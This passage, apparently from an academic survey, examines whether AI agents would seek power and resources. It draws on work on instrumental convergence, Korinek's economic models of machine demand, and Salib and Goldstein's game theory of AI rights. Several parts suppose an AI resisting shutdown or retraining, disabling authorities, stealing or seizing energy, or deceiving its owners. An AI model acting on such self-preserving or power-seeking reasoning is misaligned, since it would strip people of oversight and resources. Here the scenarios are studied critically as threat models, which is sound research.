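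Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which develops his earlier critique and repeats much of it, makes a different objection to the same inference. He argues that agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice one for another. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that agents can want resources without pursuing them to extremes, since most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents would probably pursue power or resources so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

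An agent that pursues resources must still choose between buying them and taking them. Suppose the smelter's machines can buy extra power for $50,000 or steal it by hacking the grid. If theft carries a 1% risk that the authorities close a plant worth $10 million, its expected cost is $100,000, so the machines should buy. If better hacking reduces the risk to 0.1%, the expected cost drops to $10,000, and theft becomes the better option unless the machines object to it. Electricity is equally useful in both cases, so we can't predict from its usefulness alone whether the machines would buy it or steal it.

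### Gallow's biases

Gallow tests the thesis using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows, and represents those desires by randomly assigning each possible world a number for how much she likes it. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and that how much Sia likes some worlds is independent of how much she likes the rest.

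It follows that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is gathering resources and the other is doing nothing. When there are three or more actions, however, some can be more likely than others to be the one Sia most prefers, and Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with more predictable outcomes. If an action could lead to many different worlds, its expected value averages good worlds with bad ones, so it is usually middling. A predictable action is more often very good or very bad, so it is more likely to be the best available. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the most predictable of three actions has a 38% chance of being chosen and the least predictable has a 29% chance. He doubts that this favours gathering resources or technology, because the results of doing so can be hard to predict.

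Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and a change of desires would guarantee that she took the first. If she keeps her desires, she can get whichever prize she now prefers. She therefore compares the better of two worlds with a third, in which her desires change and she takes the first prize. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three.

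Finally, Sia tends to make choices that lead to more choices. If she can take a prize today or wait for one of three later ones, she will wait three times in four, as in the counting example. Gallow warns that this is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so with random desires she will probably play.

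Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that these biases alone do not make catastrophe the default outcome. They might even count against removing people, because the result would depend on how people fought back, which is hard to predict, and a world without them might leave Sia with fewer choices.

Critics of the paper reply that its models contain no action resembling resource acquisition. Resources matter because they put an agent in a better position later. The question is therefore whether most good plans begin by gathering resources. This can be true even if the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

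Sia can have a reason to gather resources even if we can't predict which outcome she will prefer. Suppose she has ten moves to set a dial that starts at 0 and runs from −100 to 100. By hand, she can move it at most one notch per move in either direction, so she can reach 21 settings. If she spends her first move fitting a motor, she can move it up to ten notches in each of the remaining nine, so she can reach 181 settings, including those 21. Suppose also that she cares only about the final setting and her preferences are random, so she is equally likely to prefer either of any two settings. There is then an 88% chance that the motor gets her a setting she likes better, and no chance that it leaves her worse off.

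Gallow could accept the motor as a case of his bias towards more choices. He could also say that a real agent might care how it reached a setting, just as an agent calculating pi might not want to interrupt its sums to seize more computers. If Sia has independent random preferences over every detail of every possible history, it is much harder to say that resources would usually help her.

The disagreement therefore depends on which goals are realistic. On Gallow's assumptions, one extra gram of aluminium could turn Sia's favourite world into her least favourite. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, instead defines convergence over goals that can be described compactly. "Turn the dial as far right as possible" is one such goal, and the motor serves it better because it takes the dial to 90 rather than 10. The goals that people give to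 machines in an economy will mostly be compact, so the critics seem right about those, though it's less clear that they are right about goals that machines pick up by accident.

### Thorstad on what the theorems leave out

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues are about an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever those are, and so don't prove what the argument for catastrophe requires. An agent could seek power in this sense to save whales or help humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly if an agent is already doing harm, because people might then be unable to stop it, but a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that the agent would do harm.

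The best reply is that scarcity can supply the missing step in the argument. When a smelter and a town need the same electricity, machines that gain power can easily leave residents with less. But the theorems do not show this, and it has to be shown for each goal and each resource.

Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the practice of predicting what agents will do by counting the states open to them. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which an agent might count sheep forever. There are more options inside Dreamland than outside it, so by the same counting most agents should go there and stay. If that is true, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it's false because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

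The four-outcome example has the same weakness. If the three outcomes the agent keeps open are effectively the same, their values are no longer independent, and the chance that keeping them is best falls from 75% to 50%. Defenders of the argument can reply that extra electricity differs from an extra sheep because it makes a real difference to how much metal the smelter produces. But that reply relies on knowing something about the goal, and the theorems were meant to work without that.

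Thorstad also denies that we can judge how likely an agent is to have certain goals by counting possible goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but Thorstad isn't just lucky not to be that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more possible criminals without making him any more likely to have become one. Similarly, developers choose rewards and training data for a reason, so the resulting goals aren't random.

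Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that this may be hard. Thorstad himself discusses two examples of goals that went wrong, both involving gathering too much. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and in new environments it chopped them down so fast that it caused deforestation.

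These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects more capable ones with broader training to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked if it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that such models understand the objection, but weak evidence about what they would do. Thorstad makes the same distinction in his earlier paper, saying that moral understanding and moral motivation need separate arguments. A better test would be whether models take more resources than a task needs when they have the chance.

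An agent might object strongly to disempowering people and still do it if it could gain enough in return, a problem Thorstad calls "rapid swamping" in his account of severe misalignment. Suppose an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 points and gains one point from each unit of resources it controls. It would disempower people if doing so brought it 5,000 extra units, but not if it brought only 500. An agent that could gain at most 900 points in total would never disempower them. An open-ended goal is therefore most dangerous when its value keeps rising fast enough to outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

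### Tarsney on how much the thesis predicts

Tarsney tries to find a version of the thesis that is both general and true. He represents an agent's position by all the probabilities its choices could give to various outcomes. For instance, an agent that can guarantee either of two outcomes has more power than one that can guarantee only the first. He then asks what an agent with random goals would choose. He assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain not to be completely indifferent. These assumptions are weaker than Gallow's because they don't require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

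Tarsney's positive results apply fairly well to money. An agent with $200 can do everything it could do with $100, since it can leave the rest unspent. Tarsney proves that when one position offers every option another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the larger position also improves the agent's control over outcomes in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

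Gallow thinks that results of this kind can be too easy to prove. If power means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it's obviously worth having, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will wave birthday candles. Tarsney grants that his proofs are elementary, but replies that they still show that agents would give something up to gain power, and that they also cover more specific aims such as survival and gathering information. He calls the link to resources "a bit more tenuous", because it assumes that money, energy or computing power would help with any goal.

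The larger difficulty is that real choices involve trade-offs. An agent that spends a year acquiring a power station can't spend that year on something else, so neither choice leaves open every option that the other does. Tarsney proves that when we know so little about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions by power could predict their choices.

His proof uses two kinds of power that different agents would rank differently. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should take the first position, which makes a good result certain, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second,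 which raises its chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2. No single ranking of the two positions by power would therefore predict both agents' choices.

Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis may have limited predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost with certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless they had to give up too much to get it or already expected to do very well without it. In a world of many powerful agents, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life, so the thesis may be little help in predicting what agents would do.

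This objection has a partial reply in an economy, where money makes many options comparable because a larger budget allows every purchase that a smaller one does. If two offers to the smelter's machines differ only in how much the machines could spend, predicting that they will take the larger is about as safe as such predictions get. The prediction is much less safe if getting the money means taking on debt, handing over control or making enemies.

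### The goals, options and opponents the argument needs

The argument is strongest when we already know something about the goal. For the smelter's machines, whose goal is to make as much metal as possible, the argument needs no assumption about random goals, and much of what Gallow and Thorstad say about counting no longer applies. That assumption matters for the claim that machines in general, including those whose goals nobody knows, would gather resources. Even with a known goal, the argument requires that the agent have no other aim that outweighs it, such as a strong objection to leaving the town without heat.

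The agent also needs a way to get resources that does its goal more good than harm. The milk-delivery agent has none, because any detour makes it late. The smelter's machines have one if their owners let them reinvest what they earn, but otherwise they would have to deceive their owners or steal.

Whether this harms anyone depends on what other agents want and what they can do about it. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody is worse off. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' power. The town and the smelter are in this position once the power plants reach capacity.

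An agent has reason to steal what it could buy only if others can't effectively resist or punish the theft, and permanently disempowering humanity would require an enormous advantage over everyone who resisted. Gallow and Thorstad mostly discuss whether machines would go that far, and their objections are strongest on that question. Ordinary competition requires much less. Machines can outbid the town for electricity if more electricity would still advance their goal, they are allowed to spend money, and they have more of it than the residents.

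## The view that machines are a separate source of demand

Machines can outbid a town for resources whether they are buying for their owners or for goals of their own. The economist Anton Korinek sets aside the question of whose goals the purchases serve and counts what people and machines each consume. In talks in 2018 and 2019, he treated them as two types of the same economic entity, both sources of demand. Whether the machines' demand makes people poorer then depends on how productive the machines are and who owns the scarce resources that both need.

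### People and machines in one set of accounts

Economists normally describe people as agents who consume, work and have preferences, and machines as objects that receive investment and provide services. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both in the same terms. Each uses up, or absorbs, output, and each supplies labour or other services. Each behaves as if it had preferences. And the numbers of each grow or shrink with the amount it absorbs:

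N′ = G(x) × N.

N is the number of people or machines now, N′ is the number in the next period, x is the amount each one absorbs, and G(x) is the resulting growth factor. Numbers stay constant when G(x) is 1. The level of x at which this happens is subsistence for people and, for machines, upkeep such as electricity, repairs and replacements.

Korinek writes total production as

Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T).

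Y is total output. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are the productivity of a unit of each. T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy, and F is the rule that turns these inputs into output. All output goes to people or to machines, so

X_h + X_m = Y,

where X_h is everything that people absorb and X_m is everything that machines absorb. A unit of output that goes into a machine is a unit that people don't get in that period, but the machine may add more than one unit to Y.

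Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied this division to the United States. In the second quarter of 2018, at an annual rate, people absorbed $13.9 trillion through consumption, or 68% of GDP, and machines absorbed $3.6 trillion through investment, or 18%. He counted $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared. He thought the machine figure was much too low, because firms record most of their spending on AI systems as running costs. In one respect the figure may be too high, because investment in the national accounts includes new houses.

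Korinek estimates that the machines' economy grew at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy almost stagnated, according to the Darden School of Business. The accounts show how much output goes into machines, but they don't show when this leaves people worse off.

### The absorption frontier

That step is what Korinek calls the absorption frontier: all the combinations of people and machines that an economy could sustain indefinitely. In his simplest version, people and machines do the same work, and each additional worker adds less than the one before because all of them share the same land:

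Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α).

In a competitive market, α is the share of output that goes to the owners of the fixed factor. Suppose α is 1/2 and there are 100 units of land. Each person supplies one unit of labour with a productivity of 1 and needs one unit of output to live. Without machines, output is the square root of 100 × L_h, so the economy can sustain 100 people, who produce the 100 units they need.

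The next case adds machines that each supply one unit of labour and need one unit of upkeep. If a machine is only as productive as a person, each machine reduces the number of people the economy can sustain by one. If it is six times as productive, the economy can sustain 180 people alongside 120 machines. Output is then 300, of which people consume 180 and machines use 120.

Korinek's condition for machines to increase the number of people the economy can sustain is

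(1 − α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h,

where s_m is a machine's upkeep and s_h is a person's subsistence. With these numbers, a machine has to be more than twice as productive as a person. In the economy of 100 people, the average worker produces one unit, but an additional worker adds only half a unit because the land is already in use. A machine no better than a person would therefore add half a unit and absorb a whole one.

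Even very productive machines become rivals to people once there are enough of them. In the table, machines are still six times as productive as people, and only the ownership of land changes. Each group lives on its wages and the rent from its land, and it grows or shrinks until that income just covers its needs.

| Share of land that people own | People | Machines | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
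| All | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Half | 129 | 331 | 460 |
| A quarter | 73 | 458 | 531 |
| None | 0 | 600 | 600 |

As people's share of the land falls from all to none, output doubles and the human population falls from 180 to zero.

When people own all the land, their wages cover only a sixth of what they need, compared with half before the machines arrived, and rent pays for the rest. Each machine earns exactly its upkeep. Korinek points out that we can describe this outcome as people owning everything, including the machines, or as the machines being "emancipated but broke". The numbers are the same either way, so in this model giving machines legal freedom would not in itself make people poorer, though giving them the land would.

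The table also shows when machines absorb output at people's expense, which happens when an additional machine absorbs more than it adds. When people own half the land, one more machine adds about 0.65 units of output and absorbs a full unit. An owner who wanted income would not pay for that machine, and it can keep running only because the machines' own rent covers the difference. The smelter's machines do something similar when they buy power with revenue that a profit-seeking owner would have kept.

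Korinek suggests that machines might come to hold more resources than their upkeep requires by collecting "agency rents", the extra income an agent can keep because its owner cannot supervise it closely. A manager who overpays himself collects such a rent, and a sufficiently intelligent machine might too. Korinek also suggests that machines could accumulate resources lawfully by being more productive or more patient than people.

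### How a fixed factor brings rivalry back

Machine labour could be fairly harmless to workers if production does not depend on anything in fixed supply. In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity* (2018), Korinek reports that if machines can do all human work and nothing else is scarce, the economy can keep growing by building more machines. Wages need not fall, even though workers' share of income does. If production also needs something that cannot be reproduced, such as land, its owners eventually receive all the gains and workers end up worse off.

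In the numerical example, going from 100 people to 180 people and 120 highly productive machines increases effective labour ninefold, from 100 to 900. A person's wage would still cover half of subsistence if land also increased ninefold, but it covers only a sixth because the amount of land stays the same.

This resembles the world that Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which population grew to the limits of the food supply. According to Korinek's summary of his research in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, land was the most valuable resource in that period, and labour was worth little because population growth kept it plentiful. Industry later expanded output faster than the population grew, which made workers scarce and valuable. Machines that can build more machines would make labour plentiful again, and much faster than people could by having children.

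*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how this might work physically. Machines would extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build factories and power plants, and produce the chips needed to train the AI that controls the robots. Trammell and Korinek review models of AI and growth and find that self-replicating capital typically speeds up growth. *Superintelligence 17* summarizes a chapter in which Bostrom argues that if new AIs received resources from a common pool, their population would probably grow until resources limited it, because the kinds that reproduced most would become the most common.

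Korinek turns this into what he calls an iron law. If machines keep becoming more productive, both human wages and the number of people fall towards zero unless one of three things is true:

- people keep all the rent on the fixed factor, so that machines have no property rights of their own
- machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to make human goods
- human labour remains essential to something that machines need

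The last condition fails by definition in an automated economy, where machines can do all productive work. The condition about separate resources might hold for some goods, such as raw silicon, which people have little direct use for. It is unlikely to hold for energy, which is used to grow food and heat homes as well as to run computers.

The law looks too pessimistic about ownership. Korinek's slides contain no proof of it, and in his one-good example people don't need to keep everything. If they kept a quarter of the land while machine productivity doubled from 6 to 12, the economy could sustain 139 people instead of 73, because their rents would rise. The law therefore seems to also assume that people would gradually lose whatever share they had. They might, for example, sell land to pay for food if their wages had collapsed.

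How tightly the fixed factor limits production matters just as much. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) also treats AI agents as users of resources in parallel with people, and it assumes that society's total resources stay constant while the number of agents grows. Under that assumption, any resource an agent uses on its own is unavailable to people. Machines could ease some of these limits, though, and could expand the supply of energy more readily than the supply of good locations.

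### Who can pay for a unit of energy

The same mechanism works through ordinary prices. Suppose a machine can turn one unit of energy into output worth 5, and its other upkeep costs 2. Its operator can pay up to 3 for the unit. A household that needs a unit but earns only 2 cannot match that, so it goes without. A household that already owns a unit can sell it for 3 or use it for heating.

Whether the price reaches 3 depends on how scarce energy is. Suppose there are 100 units of energy, 60 households that need one each, and 30 machines that can use one each. Total demand is 90 units, so there is enough for everyone, and competition between sellers keeps the price close to the cost of supply. With 120 machines, the operators could use all the energy, and they would bid against each other until the price reached 3. Households that earned 2 and owned no energy could not then afford any.

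General economic growth might not help these households. If better technology raised the machine's output to 8 and its upkeep stayed at 2, an operator could pay up to 6 for energy. A household whose income had doubled to 4 still could not afford energy, even though it could buy twice as much of anything whose price had not changed.

Song makes ownership explicit in a similar way, by writing a person's wealth as

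m + pE,

where m is the person's stock of the basic resource, E is the amount of the fixed asset they own, and p is its price. If we treat the household's income of 2 as m, a household without energy has 2 at any price. One with a unit of energy has 5 when the price is 3 and 8 when the price is 6. A price rise that shuts out one household makes its neighbour richer.

This calculation does not depend on the machine's goal. The operator could bid 3 whether the machine produced medicine that people buy or computer chips for its own use. Goals can still make things worse, because a machine that valued output for its own sake and had savings might pay more than 3, running at a loss that an ordinary owner would avoid. But a bid of 3 is already enough to outbid a household that earns 2.

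### Machines producing for machines

People sometimes argue that an automated economy could never leave them behind, because firms need customers. In a 1982 *Scientific American* article, the economist Wassily Leontief raised a related worry, stated in the subtitle, that the economy could suffer when workers displaced by machines lost their purchasing power.

Korinek calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand. Every sale gives somebody an income, and goods go unsold only if whoever receives the income doesn't spend it. In the bottom row of the table, 600 machines produce 600 units of output and use all of it for upkeep. For example, a mine could sell ore to a smelter, which sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots back to the mine. Firms already trade with each other in this way, and nothing in the accounts requires the chain to end with a household, so X_h can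 be zero.

The model by Ely and Szentes mentioned earlier reaches the same outcome because buyers cannot tell mutant machines from sound ones. In Korinek's version, this outcome occurs even if buyers can tell the machines apart, as long as the income from land goes towards running machines, either because machines own the land or because those who do own it always reinvest.

This is a strong answer to the claim that businesses would have to keep people solvent out of self-interest. It does much less to show whether a machine-only economy is likely. People own the land and the companies at the start, and the accounts give no reason why they would stop spending the income on themselves. Korinek still treats a shrinking role for human consumption as something to plan for. In *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025), he said that governments might eventually have to tax the capital behind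 AI systems if human consumption became less important to the economy.

### Horses and people

Horses are the best-known precedent for workers who stopped being worth their upkeep. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses did when tractors replaced them. Korinek illustrates his framework with horses because they ate feed, supplied labour and lived in symbiosis with people for centuries.

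For a long time, new technology seemed to help horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only three million were left. *Learning more from horse employment history* explains that railways took over long journeys but created a lot of local haulage for horses at either end, while tractors and motor vehicles improved until they could do nearly everything a horse could.

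The same post shows why a relative advantage was not enough to keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and using it for one acre frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and horses still disappeared. The author suspects that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get similarly cheaper, and concedes that AI might lower people's living costs more broadly than tractors lowered those of horses. Such savings would be smallest for costs that depend on something in fixed supply, such as the rent on a well-located home.

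Leontief's comparison has been a poor forecast so far. *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) notes that American unemployment exceeded 10% when Leontief was writing in 1982 but did not keep rising over the following decades, although inequality did grow. This is only modest reassurance about an automated economy, because the number of horses also rose for decades before a general substitute arrived.

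Critics also say that people are much more versatile than horses. *You are not a horse* argues that horses had basically one job, whereas demand for human labour would reach zero only if no purchase anywhere involved a person at any stage, including design, delivery and cleaning. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people want some services, such as coaching, from other people. That demand could survive full automation, but the income from it might not cover the cost of energy. If two households pay each other 10 a week for coaching, both record higher incomes, but together they have no more to spend on power than before. To buy more, they would need a customer who already owns something scarce.

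Ownership is a much more important difference. Horses owned nothing, so they had no other income when their work was no longer worth their feed. Leontief himself gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm family that had mechanised over half a century. Its members worked far fewer hours and might have earned no more in wages than before, but they lived much better because they owned the machines. Conversable Economist replies that about 90% of their neighbours had left farming over the same period. Both outcomes fit the energy example, in which the family is like the household that owns a unit. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2015) raises the question of what would happen to people without property if the marginal person, like the marginal horse, were no longer worth the cost of keeping.

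Leontief himself also noted that horses couldn't vote. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes his remark that if they could have joined a political party, they might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress". Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to Alaska, where voters decided two to one to create a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 each in 2014. Residents with no land or job therefore still receive some of the income from a resource that nobody can reproduce.

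## The view that property rights would turn rivalry into trade

A household that owns scarce energy can gain by selling it to a machine's operator. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should make such trades possible with machines that have their own goals, by letting them make contracts, hold property and sue. They argue that an AI with these rights would do better by trading with people than by fighting them.

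Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, have in mind AIs that have different goals from people, can anticipate how people will respond, and are roughly as capable as people. Similar capability matters because people could switch off a much weaker AI, and a much stronger one might have nothing to fear from them. The proposal is meant to keep people safe, so it doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

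### Why each side would attack

Current law treats an AI as its developer's property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals once the company shuts it down, so it has reason to resist. Because the police and the government would take the company's side, the AI also has reason to disable them. The company benefits from replacing the AI, but everyone shares the risk that it will retaliate.

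Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

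If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and people face the same choice. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each side gets 1,000 when both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

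Only the order of the numbers matters. It assumes that a successful attacker takes over the loser's resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war between two prepared sides destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The article is therefore better evidence about what could end such a conflict than about how likely one is. The smelter's machines, for example, would be in this game only if they had a real chance of defeating everyone who might help their owners switch them off.

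### Rights that would not help

Threatening an AI with punishment would change little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A more obvious solution is to give it a right not to be shut down, deleted or reprogrammed, though people could still make it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when the AI obeys and people exploit it, this right raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and reduces people's from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, which would give it 1,000, and people still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

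This peace is fragile. The AI will fight unless it receives more than 1,000. People must keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone, and then its best move is to attack them. Both conditions can hold only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. At 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind can solve it. Trust is also a problem, because anything the right gives the AI comes from people, who therefore have a reason to take it back.

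Salib and Goldstein think that some other rights would make people less safe. An AI with a right to improve itself might quickly become too strong to need peace, and one with a right to copy itself could soon outnumber people. A right to privacy would let an AI hide new abilities, and wars are more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength. They make no firm prediction about political rights, but note that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts without a vote.

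### How contracts change the game

Ordinary trade can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Each would gain by taking what the other offers and giving nothing in return, so without a way to enforce the deal they won't trade. If the victim can sue, neither gains by cheating, and the trade leaves each of them with 3.

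An AI and humanity couldn't use a contract to rule out war, because the winner might leave no court where the loser could sue. But they could make small bargains that courts can enforce, such as trading an hour of computing time for help with a vaccine. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue over deliberate harm so that people couldn't dictate terms by threatening to destroy it.

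Salib and Goldstein let the two sides repeat such a bargain for as long as neither attacks. Each side gains 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds each has 5,001, more than it could get from an unopposed attack. Trading is then the best response to a partner who trades. This holds only if neither side knows which round will be the last, since otherwise each would have a reason to attack just before the end.

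The 1,667 rounds are less reassuring than they seem, because a player who attacks in the article's game ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. An AI that had made 6,000 from trade would therefore lose by attacking. A real attacker could presumably keep its earnings, so it would compare the 5,000 with what it expected from future trade. Trade would remain the better choice only while it expected at least 1,667 more rounds, no matter how many had already passed.

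Whether the AI prefers trade also depends on how patient it is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. But if each round is worth a fraction d less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of rounds is worth only 3/d in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With one round a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade. With one round a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year, and above that no number of rounds would make it prefer trade. A small chance in each round that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as discounting.

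The game also gives the winner of a war a fixed sum, while trade keeps producing gains. In an automated economy, though, an AI that had seized everything could keep producing by itself. If it could make 4 a round alone but only 3 a round from trade, its total from trade would never match its total from war.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. In one experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. But these findings are about groups of people, and neither side could easily have replaced everything the other had to offer.

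### What people would have to sell

At first, people would have plenty to sell, because they own the computers, power stations and land. Salib and Goldstein recognise that these sales would prevent conflict only until the AI had bought what it wanted. People could rent this property out instead, but an AI that needed nothing else from them would have a reason to seize it and stop paying. In the long run, the argument therefore depends on the AI still needing human labour.

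People may stay better than machines at some tasks for longer than expected, perhaps because human hands are better than robotic ones at delicate work. Salib and Goldstein expect people to lose this lead eventually, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others do it faster.

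Suppose the smelter needs metal and repairs, and a machine is better than a person at producing both.

| | Metal per hour | Repairs per hour | Metal given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 kg | 10 | 10 kg |
| Person | 1 kg | 2 | 0.5 kg |

At a price of 4 kg of metal per repair, both gain from trade. A person who does two repairs in an hour earns 8 kg, instead of the 1 kg they could have made in that time. The machine saves 12 minutes, in which it makes 20 kg of metal, so it gains 12 kg after paying the worker.

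The machine would never give more than 20 kg for those two repairs. If the worker needs 25 kg for each hour of work to cover food, housing and power, even the best possible terms are too low to live on. This illustrates Korinek's warning that gains from trade don't guarantee a living income.

Better machines could raise or lower this limit. If they became ten times faster at making metal, the most they would pay for an hour of human work would rise to 200 kg. If they became ten times faster at repairs instead, it would fall to 2 kg, and if they improved equally at both, it would stay at 20 kg. Salib and Goldstein are right that more capable AIs can have more to gain from hiring people, but only if the AIs improve faster at other work than at the work people do for them.

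Whether an AI gains from hiring people also depends on which resource it is short of. An AI can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to run out of chips or energy before it runs out of time. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, hiring people frees chips for more valuable work, and the AI can pay them in energy. But suppose energy is scarce, an hour of machine work takes 1 megawatt-hour, and supporting a person takes half a megawatt-hour for each hour they work. Two repairs save the machine only a fifth of a megawatt-hour, so the worker uses more energy than they save. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

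Proponents of this view reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips rather than electricity. This could happen for a while, but machines in an automated economy could also build chip factories, which run on electricity. As long as more electricity lets the machines make more chips, supplying people with power means making fewer chips.

### A model in which the strong and the weak do not trade

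*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu et al., 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about trade between unequal agents. In its model, a fixed amount of money circulates among people and AIs. Each agent chooses once and for all what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and on those of every other agent, and cares only about its long-run average benefit. An agent keeps the money it spends on itself, but gets back what it spends elsewhere only if others buy from it.

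Suppose agent B spends all its money on agent A's products. If A spends all its money on B's products, each holds half the money on average, but if A buys only its own products, it ends up with all the money. A should therefore buy from B only if a dollar spent on B's products brings A at least twice the benefit of a dollar spent on its own. Cai and colleagues prove that the two agents trade in equilibrium only if both can at least double their benefit per dollar by trading.

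They then consider two powerful AIs and two less capable people, and assume that any buyer gets more from a dollar spent on either AI than from a dollar spent on either person. An AI has no reason to buy from a person, since it could get more by spending the money on itself, and would keep the money too. A person who buys from an AI never gets the money back, and in the long run has none left. So in every equilibrium of this model, the AIs and the people do not trade, and the AIs contribute nothing to the people's welfare.

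The people in this model can still trade with each other, and they compete with the AIs only for money, so the result does not imply that AIs would harm them. But if the result held in the world that Salib and Goldstein describe, it would remove the gains that are supposed to make peace worthwhile.

The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that AIs always offer better value for money. Comparative advantage normally makes this false. In the smelter example, a machine gives up 10 kg of metal if it does a repair itself but can pay a person 4 kg to do it, so the person is better value despite being slower. Cai and colleagues leave different kinds of products, discounting and growth in the money supply for future work. Without discounting, a sick person in their model would refuse to buy a cure from an AI, because the money would never come back.

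The paper therefore describes what could happen when the argument from comparative advantage fails, without refuting the argument. A worker who needs 25 kg an hour to live must charge 12.5 kg for each repair, while a machine can do its own repairs for 10 kg each. The machine is then better value even for repairs, as the paper assumes, so it stops hiring people.

### Whether each side would believe the other

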